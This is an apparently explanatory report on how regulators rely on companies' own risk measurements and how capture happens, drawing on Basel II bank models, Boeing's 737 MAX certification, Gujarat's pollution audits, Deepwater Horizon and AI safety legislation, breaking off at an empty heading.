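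In December 2018 the British government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new blocks of flats in England more than 18 metres high. It went further than its own reviewer, the engineer Judith Hackitt, who had favoured an outcomes-based approach and not recommended a ban. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, a new regulator must approve the design of a tall block of flats before construction starts, and developers can no longer choose who checks it. The people responsible for occupied blocks must also produce safety cases.

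Most of these rules meet the Robens committee's test for when to prescribe, because they deal with well-defined hazards that are unlikely to change soon. But the rules came after the harm, and a rule against one bad design gives little protection against the next one. Detailed rules have not ended New Zealand's leaks either. BRANZ (2020) reported that several recent studies had found leaks in houses less than ten years old.

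## What happens when companies, or auditors they pay, measure the risk?

Companies that measure their own risks tend to report too little risk when a higher figure would cost them money. German banks underestimated defaults on loans for which their own estimates determined how much capital they needed. Boeing did not properly tell the US aviation regulator how powerful it had made the flight-control software that later helped cause two crashes. Outside auditors do not solve this problem if the company picks and pays them, as the rigged fire tests behind Grenfell's cladding might suggest. But in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, changing who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

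### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have at stake, and it absorbs losses before the bank's lenders and depositors do. Under the first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I (1988), an ordinary company loan required the same capital however likely the borrower was to repay, so banks could earn more by making riskier loans without adding capital. The second agreement, Basel II, let banks calculate their required capital from their own estimates of each borrower's risk if a supervisor had approved their models. This is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that it uses a statistical model instead of a rulebook.

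The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the formula that turns these estimates into a capital requirement. Without its adjustment for the length of the loan, it is:

K = LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1−R)) − PD]

- K is the capital required, as a share of the loan.
- PD is the probability that the borrower will default within a year.
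- LGD, or loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank would lose if that happened.
- R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together with the economy. Regulators set it.
- Φ is the standard normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a score.
- 0.999 sets the severity of the test, a year so bad that only one in 1,000 would be worse.

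The long term beginning with Φ gives the share of such borrowers that would default in that terrible year. The formula then subtracts PD, because banks should cover ordinary losses from interest and from money they set aside. What remains, multiplied by LGD, is the unexpected loss that capital has to absorb. With an LGD of 45% and an R of 0.2, the results are:

| Stated PD | Defaults in the terrible year | Minus PD | Capital required |
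|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.6% | 13.6% | 6.1% of the loan |
| 0.5% | 9.1% | 8.6% | 3.9% of the loan |

A bank that halves its risk estimate for €100 million of loans frees about €2.2 million of capital, which it can use to lend more. The Basel Committee knew banks had an incentive to hold as little capital as possible, and relied on supervisors to check the banks' models.

A bank's risk estimates are hard to check because defaults are rare. Suppose a bank says each of its 200 borrowers has a 0.5% chance of defaulting in a year, when the true chance is 1%. Its estimate implies one default a year, but the true average is two. If defaults are independent, the bank will still see one or none in about 40% of years, so a single good year is weak evidence that the estimate was honest.

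### What German banks reported

Germany adopted Basel II in 2007, and supervisors approved the banks' models gradually, one group of loans at a time. For several years, the same bank estimated the chance of default for all these loans, but its estimates determined how much capital it had to hold for only some of them. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used this overlap to test whether estimates changed when capital requirements depended on them.

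Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the new approach, but they were the largest and made about half of the loans. Between 2008 and 2012, the average estimated chance of default on their model-based loans was 1.8%, while 2.1% to 3.0% of these loans defaulted each year. On the loans where the estimates did not affect capital requirements, the average estimate was 2.6%, and 1.9% to 2.6% defaulted each year. The recession therefore cannot easily explain the underestimates, since the same banks made reasonable or slightly cautious estimates for their other loans in the same years.

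The two groups of loans might still have gone to different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that had borrowed from two of these banks, one under each system. For the same firm in the same year, risk estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they were used to set the bank's capital requirement. As a result, a typical loan needed 12.5% to 17.5% less capital.

The errors were largest where they reduced required capital the most. In the formula above, cutting the estimated default rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers required capital by 2.2 percentage points, but cutting it from 5% to 4.5% lowers required capital by about 0.7 points. Among the quarter of model-based loans that banks rated safest, the average estimate was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%, about nine times as high. Banks with thinner capital also gave lower estimates for the same firm. By a rough calculation,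 using actual defaults would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The banks seem to have known about the risk they did not report, because they charged average interest of 8.8% on model-based loans and 7.9% on the others. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because the researchers had to work out the interest rates indirectly and could do so for only a small share of the loans. The banks may also have underestimated the risk unintentionally. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the business, so a bank can end up with the loans whose risk it underestimated. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened too, but the buffer of shareholders' money was too small in either case.

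Supervisors had approved all these models. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of settings, and supervisors examined them one at a time, which left few defaults to judge each model by. The worst errors were on loans made after the reform. Banks did not lower the risk estimates on existing loans when a model took effect, a change that would have been easy to spot. Yet Germany's central bank already held the estimates and the defaults in its credit register, where the researchers got them. Supervisors lacked the interest rates, but they could have compared the estimates with actual defaults across all the banks together.

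### Several banks, one borrower

American data allow a more direct comparison, because several banks often share one large loan and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than banks with more capital did on the same loans.

An earlier version of the study, from 2014, reports figures for 15 very large banks between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the middle estimate for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with a main capital ratio one percentage point lower reported default probabilities 0.07 points lower on average. This difference is small for one loan, but across whole portfolios the gap between weakly and strongly capitalised banks was about one percentage point.

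The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time, so it can't be explained by banks with little capital always having been more relaxed about risk. It was stronger for privately held borrowers, about which outsiders know less and banks have more room for judgement. The weaker banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well, which suggests that these banks left information out of their estimates that they used when setting prices.

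The study compares banks' estimates with each other, not with defaults, so it does not show which bank was right. The bias was strongest among riskier borrowers, whereas in the German study it was strongest among the safest. Plosser and Santos suggest that a bank must shift a risky borrower's estimate further to save the same amount of capital. More importantly, in both studies the banks with the most to gain reported the least risk.

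### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new American airliner, but it has long let qualified people in the industry do much of this work on its behalf. Under the system in force when Boeing developed the 737 MAX, Boeing selected, paid and managed the employees who acted for the FAA. These employees formed a unit of about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

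Boeing wanted the MAX to fly so much like older 737s that pilots would need little retraining. But its engines were larger and sat further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. On each flight, false readings from a single sensor set off MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

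Boeing first presented MCAS to the FAA as a small addition to an existing system, for use in rare high-speed conditions. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in June 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not.

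In its final report, published in September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee said that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency.

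Boeing also had a financial reason to play MCAS down. It had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed the risk that calling MCAS a new function would lead to more certification work and training, and proposed describing it to outsiders as part of the older system. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but their careers depended on Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the respondents in this role said they perceived undue pressure.

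The committee's Democratic majority wrote its report, so some caution is reasonable. But the inspector general reached similar conclusions about delegation in February 2021. He found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation system did not do enough to make Boeing's certifying employees independent. Boeing admitted in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury later acquitted him.

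Boeing's silence only partly explains the second crash. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

In December 2020 Congress changed the law to require manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, give the FAA a say in which company employees act on its behalf, and bar company managers from interfering with those employees. These rules bring delegation closer to Braithwaite's scheme, but the manufacturer still pays the employees.

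### The Gujarat audit experiment

Gujarat's experience shows that an outside auditor may be little more independent than an employee. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for a false report.

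A factory could shop around for an auditor who would give it a good report. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new rules for two years.

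| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the readings? | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of them without warning |
| Did accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, from the second year, with fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

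To check how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also had the engineering colleges test some plants that were still using it. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had also reported 73% of the plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level, when only 19% were in that range. With a reading just under the limit, a plant could avoid trouble without appearing suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

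The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many plants as just below the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting better people.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system, mostly because they released less into water. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving severe penalties mostly for extreme polluters, which gave other plants less reason to change even when reports were accurate. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure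 warnings or orders to cut off the electricity, compared with under 10% for plants just above the limit.

The researchers put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. The experiment covered only two years in one state. Over a longer period, the people doing the re-checks might start colluding with the auditors.

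### What made the measurements honest?

The experiment combined its changes, so its results don't show how much each one contributed. The changes probably depended on one another. An auditor assigned by the state can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings. Re-checks alone leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, because lenient auditors get hired again. If only the fee rises, a dishonest auditor can take the extra money and stay dishonest.

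Some evidence favours paying auditors for accuracy. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when their pay began to depend on the re-checks. But the researchers did not assign this change at random, so something else that happened at the same time could have caused the jump.

The other cases are consistent with this reasoning. Banks had to get their models approved, but Plosser and Santos note that the American rules set no penalty for models that performed badly. At Boeing, the people measuring the risk worked for the company that would pay for a bad result. All three industries had supervisory approval and professional certification, but neither was enough. Rotating auditors was not enough in Gujarat either, because an auditor who must leave a factory after three years still wants a reputation that will attract the next client.

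Regulators can also limit how much a company gains from a low estimate. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that when a bank uses its own models, its total risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, should be at least 72.5% of what the standard method would give. This weakens the incentive to underestimate risk without anyone having to prove that a particular model is wrong. But some banks with accurate models and safe borrowers must then hold more capital than they need.

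### Does only the company have the expertise?

Defenders of self-measurement argue that nobody outside the company knows enough to measure the risk instead. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. US airlines had also had a very safe decade while delegation was in use, so the MAX crashes do not show that the practice always fails.

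The objection is right that companies know the most. But in these cases, the main problem was that their knowledge did not reach the regulator. German banks appear to have understood their borrowers well enough to charge them the right interest, and Boeing had the simulator result. A regulator that leaves measurement to companies benefits from their expertise only if they have a reason to share it.

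Checking a measurement also takes less expertise than producing it. The FAA could have asked to see every simulator test in which MCAS activated by mistake, and had its own pilots repeat the worst one, without being able to design the MAX itself. A bank supervisor can see that nine times as many borrowers defaulted as the bank had predicted without having a better model. In Gujarat, the college engineers used the same equipment and methods as the auditors. Where the work is more complicated, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor to a company for several years, so the auditor has time to learn how the company operates.

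Behn and colleagues doubt that having regulators build the risk models would have removed the bias in banks' own models. Once a bank knew the official model, it could seek out borrowers that the model wrongly scored as safe. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. An official model would still stop the bank from choosing a flattering one, so it might reduce the bias without ending it.

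The objection is strongest for new products with rare failures. A Gujarati factory's waste water can be sampled again within days, while the errors in German banks' estimates became clear only after several years of defaults. A new aircraft has no such record of outcomes before it carries passengers, and anyone reviewing a frontier AI developer's safety claims has the same problem. An outsider can repeat the company's tests and demand the results it left out, but if neither of them has thought of the right test, they will not find the danger even if both measure honestly.

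## How does regulatory capture happen, and how can it be detected?

Regulatory capture means that an industry has used its influence to shift regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Even honest measurements do little good if they go to a captured regulator. Capture is hard to prove, because a weak rule can also come from ignorance, a small budget or voters who want cheap fuel. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the American offshore oil regulator seemed to be a clear case of capture, but the evidence that industry influence caused its failures is incomplete. In AI policy, critics accuse leading developers both of weakening safety rules and of wanting strict ones to keep out rivals, but neither accusation has been proved so far.

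### Why a small industry can beat a large public

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. That was about $25 for each American, too little to make most people study oil policy or campaign against the quota. The oil companies shared a gain worth billions, so they had a strong incentive to defend it. A politician who opposed the quota would therefore face determined opposition from the companies while gaining few votes.

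Stigler also asked why the industry had not sought a $2.5 billion cash subsidy instead, which would have been just as attractive. He answered that new refiners would have entered the industry to claim a share. He expected every industry with enough political power to try to control who could enter it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let any new major airline start up since the board was created in 1938.

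His statistical evidence was more mixed. In the early 1930s, American states set stricter truck weight limits where railways carried freight over short distances and so competed most directly with trucks. But they also allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them or the roads were better. So the railways influenced the limits, but so did farmers and perhaps the public's interest in undamaged roads.

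### Information, friendship and jobs

Regulatory capture can happen without anyone buying political influence. A regulator that lacks expertise has to get it elsewhere, and often only the industry can provide it. The US Department of the Interior turned technical standards written by the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade body, into formal regulations. Aviation officials likewise relied on Boeing's own employees to certify its aircraft.

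Regulators can also come to see the world as the industry does. Time's *The Minerals Management Service* quotes a district manager at the offshore oil regulator explaining why inspectors had accepted gifts from oil companies. The inspectors and the oil workers had known each other since childhood and hunted and fished together. An inspector in that position may not notice that friendship has affected his judgement.

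Another possible route to capture is the "revolving door" between agencies and companies. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) examined it among Australian nursing-home inspectors, separating three attitudes that people tend to lump together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes that struggled to meet the standards, and not being tough about enforcement. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Identification and sympathy were associated with hoping for a future industry job, but not with having held one.

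Makkai and Braithwaite found capture weaker and more situational than theory predicts. An inspector might sympathise with a nursing home that could not find enough nurses and still insist that it hire them. But the study measured attitudes, and inspectors who already liked the industry may have been more likely to want to work in it. If the hope of an industry job does influence inspectors, a ban on recruiting from industry would miss much of the problem. It would also deprive the agency of people who know where companies hide their mistakes.

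### A test for capture

In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new federal railway commission. He wrote that it could be made "of great use to the railroads" and would come to share their views as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

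They think that people diagnose capture far too easily, often from a motive or from the fact that a company benefited. Almost any regulation benefits somebody. Their test requires three things:

1. A statement of what the public interest required, specific enough for someone to show that it is wrong.
2. Evidence that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Evidence that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and pushed effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

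The first step is difficult because people disagree about the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the purposes written into statutes, which at least have democratic backing. That works less well when the industry has influenced the statute. The third step is also difficult, because lobbyists seldom leave a full record. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss some real cases, but they consider false alarms more common.

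Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two directions of capture. In the kind Stigler described, companies want regulation because it keeps competitors out. In the other, which they call "corrosive capture", companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss believe that most recent complaints concern corrosive capture. Capture also comes in degrees. A weakly captured agency still does more good than no regulation, so it usually makes sense to repair it.

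### The Minerals Management Service

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before BP and its contractors capped the well. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) regulated safety on such rigs, but it also leased out the seabed and collected the government's share of the revenue. The presidential commission on the spill concluded that this gave the agency "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

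The first step of the test is fairly easy here, because the agency's legal duties included safe drilling. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, found no meaningful federal rules on testing the cement that seals a well or on the negative-pressure test, which checks whether oil and gas can get into the well. The rig's crew misread that test before the blowout. Leaving both matters to the company is hard to justify under any version of the public interest. Safer work was also possible. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both.

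On the second step, the missing cement rules are ambiguous evidence. The rules had not kept up as drilling moved into deeper water, which could be plain neglect. Safety management shows a clearer departure. From the early 2000s, MMS tried to make every company show that it had a complete safety management system, as Britain had done after Piper Alpha. This did not become mandatory until September 2010, five months after the explosion.

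There is good evidence that the industry sought this delay. API steadfastly resisted the requirement and argued for voluntary practices instead. It also opposed changes to accident reporting that would have helped identify risks. People in the industry told the commission that API's safety standards had increasingly become a "lowest common denominator" that almost any operator could meet. The government copied these standards into its regulations.

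It is hard to show how much of the failure API caused. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* shows that MMS was under pressure from almost every direction to increase production. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deepwater leases. Offshore regulation was a substantial topic at 22 congressional hearings between 1982 and 1995, but at only one in the next 14 years, and that one was mainly about drilling on land. In 1990 Americans favoured protecting the environment over economic growth by nearly four to one, but by early 2010 those who put growth first led by 15 percentage points. Middlebury College's *Why Agencies Fail* similarly argues that MMS sped up permits because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to.

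The industry may still be partly responsible for the political pressure, since oil companies lobby Congress too, and a captured legislature can produce a weak agency. But Carrigan's evidence means that API's opposition alone cannot explain everything MMS failed to do. The agency also had too few people trained to judge what companies were doing.

The scandals that made MMS notorious are weaker evidence of capture than they seem. In 2008 government investigators reported that employees had taken gifts from oil companies and that two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. They worked in a unit of about 50 people that collected royalties in the form of oil and gas. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) explains that the revenue staff were based in Colorado, while the safety staff worked mainly near the Gulf. Some inspectors also took gifts,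 as the district manager admitted. But MMS had no cement-testing rule, so inspectors could not have enforced one even if none of them had taken gifts.

The evidence therefore meets the first step, and it meets the second for the safety management rule. On the third step, it shows that the industry acted deliberately and probably helped delay that rule. It does not show that the delay caused the blowout or that industry influence explains the agency's other failures. MMS itself had wanted the rule, so its officials seem more likely to have lost an argument with the industry than to have adopted its outlook.

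### Giving outsiders a seat at the table

A month after the explosion, the government broke up MMS to separate safety regulation from revenue collection. Carrigan found that this did little to change how the staff worked together. The agency's successors also still dealt with the same companies and the same trade body.

Makkai and Braithwaite favoured a different remedy, which Ayres and Braithwaite developed in *Responsive Regulation* under the name "tripartism". Public-interest groups would get the same information as the regulator and take part in its negotiations with a company. Ayres and Braithwaite would also let them take the company to court if the regulator would not. In a nursing home, a residents' group could read the inspector's findings and object if she gave the manager a year to fix a dangerous bathroom.

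The argument for tripartism follows from the enforcement pyramid. Persuasion works best when a regulator and a company deal with each other for years and build up trust, but the same conditions favour capture. A third party that sees the same documents can expose a bad bargain, so the company would have to win over two organisations instead of one. Tripartism also eases Stigler's problem, because a specialist group can study issues that no individual voter would find worth the effort.

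The group might itself be captured, or might oppose every compromise. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting rival groups compete for the seat. That helps only if several groups have the money and expertise to compete, which is doubtful in a highly technical industry. Companies will also object to sharing trade secrets, and some AI test results could help criminals as well as campaigners.

### Have AI companies weakened the rules?

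California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. For example, a July 2025 draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

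The Gujarat experiment is reasonable evidence that independent audits serve the public interest, at least when the company does not choose the auditor. An opponent could reply that few people yet know how to audit a frontier model. Dropping the audit requirement made the law more convenient for developers, so the second step is met if one accepts the first.

Evidence that companies lobbied is not enough to establish the third step. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and legislators may have trimmed this one to avoid another veto. The industry had lobbied against the earlier bill too, so the two explanations overlap. Stronger evidence would be amendments that followed a company's written requests, or testimony from legislators about why they gave up the audits.

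Career moves are a second reason for suspicion. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement the law, discloses that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is now at Anthropic and that Dean Ball, one of its advisers, is now at OpenAI. It also discloses that another writer, Michael Chen, went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of serious AI incidents. Cuéllar had earlier written a chapter for Carpenter and Moss's book, in the part on how agencies limit industry influence.

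These moves show that the companies, the state and the think tanks draw on the same small group of experts. They do not show that anyone softened the report's advice. Its summary calls for stronger evaluation of AI systems and fuller reporting of serious incidents, which people trying to please a future employer would be unlikely to recommend. The nursing-home study suggests that it would be more useful to know whether contributors hoped for company jobs while they wrote, which a disclosure of where they work now cannot establish. Chen's move may also reduce the state's dependence on companies for expertise.

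### Or do they want strict rules to shut out rivals?

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that leading developers want rules they can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot.

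*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports economist Sam Peltzman's observation that drug-safety rules and the American banking reforms of 2010 were easier for large firms to bear than for small ones, even if the rules did some good overall. If compulsory testing costs $10 million per model, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it to test one model, while a company with $50 million spends 20%.

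But Carpenter and Moss consider a motive and a likely benefit insufficient evidence of capture. Amodei's plan is also only a proposal, so no policy has changed yet. Part of it would hold back the leading developers in particular, because it includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The two charges predict different behaviour, so evidence could tell them apart:

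| What to look at | If companies want weaker rules | If companies want to shut out rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Changes they seek | Fewer audits, lower penalties, less reporting | Licences and costly duties that also cover small developers |
| Small-company exemptions | Little reason to oppose them | Strong reason to oppose them |
| Enforcement | Small budgets and few inspections | Strict enforcement, especially against newcomers |
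| Likely result | Less safety for the public | Fewer competitors, with or without more safety |

California's law gives some evidence against Sacks's version. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Anthropic endorsed the bill with this exemption for smaller developers. Endorsing it may have been easy for Anthropic, which already published a safety framework. Carpenter and Moss discuss a similar case in the cotton industry, where large firms stopped asking for changes to the dust rules once they had paid to comply. One economist inferred that the firms valued the rules as a barrier to newcomers, but Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support for the rules could explain it equally well.

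Both charges could also be true, either of different companies or of one company at different times. A developer might support testing in public while its lobbyists try to limit what the testers can see. Even opposing an exemption for small companies would not prove that a developer wants to exclude rivals, because a small company's model could be dangerous too. A better way to find out would be to offer small developers public money to pay for the same safety tests. This would remove the barrier to rivals, so a company that wanted the barrier would have reason to object, while one that cared only about safety would have little.

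## Can goal-based rules keep up with a fast-moving technology?

A good goal can stay the same while companies change their methods, but regulators still need time to find out whether companies are meeting it. American rules for genetic engineering kept up with the science because researchers paused the riskiest experiments until they knew more. British and American schemes for nanomaterials fell behind because they relied on companies to volunteer information, and few did. Frontier AI is harder to keep up with than either. Anthropic, a leading developer, promises to review its risks at least ten times as often as the law requires for a North Sea platform, but its models seem to be improving about twice as fast as they used to and are getting harder to measure.

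### Why goals should last longer than methods

The Robens committee's best argument was that technology had outpaced Britain's detailed rules. A duty to keep dangerous dust away from workers does not go out of date when a factory buys new machines.

AI developers now make a similar argument. Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listed the controls that more capable models would need. Anthropic has since dropped such lists for future models as "overly rigid", and looks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. In 2024 it also stopped fixing its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each one.

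But Anthropic's goals have not stayed the same either. It published a rewritten framework on 24 February 2026 and had revised it four times by 8 July. Three of the four revisions changed how it defined a capability threshold. It twice redefined the threshold for AI that automates AI research, a threshold it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". The changes may well be improvements, since a first attempt to define an unfamiliar danger is likely to be wrong. Harm was easier to define in factory law, because employers and inspectors have always agreed on what counts as an injury like a crushed hand.

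Goal-based rules also depend on experience, which New Zealand's building officials lacked when new kinds of wall appeared. If a technology changes every few months, a company may replace a product before anyone knows how safe it is, and a good safety record for the old product is weaker evidence about the new one.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The social control of technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can still change its course but does not know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, the technology is often too deeply embedded to control easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that by then groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed around it. By the time governments acted against leaded petrol, for example, carmakers had designed engines for it and oil companies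 had built refineries to make it.

Fast-moving technology makes the dilemma worse. Suppose that evidence of harm takes five years to appear and that an industry becomes too entrenched to change after ten. The government then has five years in which it knows about the harm and can still change the industry. If the industry becomes entrenched after three years instead, the government has no such period.

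Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He recommended decisions that people could reverse or correct once they knew more. The two technologies below suggest that this can work, but only if someone gathers the missing knowledge in the meantime.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk.

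The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment and set four levels of containment for the rest, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. Each institution had to set up a biosafety committee to review its researchers' plans, and could lose its grants if it broke the rules. From the end of 1978, each committee needed at least two members from outside the institution.

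These were detailed, prescriptive rules, but local committees applied them and the NIH could change them without a new law. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a panel of residents studied the question. In 1977 it let them go ahead with extra safeguards. Its new rules also covered private companies, which the federal guidelines did not.

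Scientists then tested the danger by putting DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria. The DNA was far less infectious there than on its own. As such evidence came in, the NIH relaxed the guidelines, first in December 1978 and then several more times. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

The biologists avoided Collingridge's dilemma by acting while few laboratories used the technique and almost nobody's income depended on it. Genentech, the company that did most to commercialise it, was founded only in 1976. The biologists also started with strict rules and loosened them, which is much easier than tightening rules on an established industry.

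The feared bacteria turned out to be mostly harmless, so the guidelines were never tested against a serious danger. Competition also strained them early. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing a rival group to copy the rat insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the copies and repeated the work with an approved one.

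### Engineered nanomaterials

Engineered nanomaterials are particles, fibres or films that are usually less than 100 nanometres across in at least one direction, about a thousandth of the width of a hair. A chemical can behave differently at that size, so older safety tests may not apply. In 2008, Craig Poland and colleagues injected long carbon nanotubes into mice and saw the kind of inflammation that asbestos causes. By then companies were selling products that contained nanomaterials, and governments did not know which products these were.

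From September 2006 to September 2008, the British environment department ran a voluntary scheme asking companies and researchers to report the nanomaterials they were making. It received 13 submissions, 11 of them from companies. Two months after the scheme ended, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, discussed Collingridge's dilemma in its report on nanomaterials and called for compulsory reporting.

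The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened its own voluntary scheme in January 2008. By December, 29 companies and trade associations had reported on 123 materials. The EPA estimated that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale had not been reported. Only four companies agreed to join the part of the scheme that would produce new test data, and the agency concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

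Reporting meant paperwork for a company and risked drawing a regulator's attention, while a rival that stayed silent lost nothing. Coglianese and Lazer give a similar reason why companies may avoid looking for their own hazards.

Compulsory rules took much longer. In January 2017, nine years after it first asked for volunteers, the EPA issued a rule requiring companies to report their nanomaterials once. European chemicals law, which Britain still followed, did not require specific safety data on nanomaterials until January 2020. France moved faster, and its compulsory register drew more than 3,000 declarations in 2013, its first year. Several companies in a French supply chain may declare the same material, so this number is not directly comparable with Britain's 13, but the difference is too large for double counting to explain.

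For about a decade, British and American regulators had goals for chemical safety but no reliable list of the materials those goals covered. No known disaster happened during that time, so the delay may have done little harm.

### How often does anyone check?

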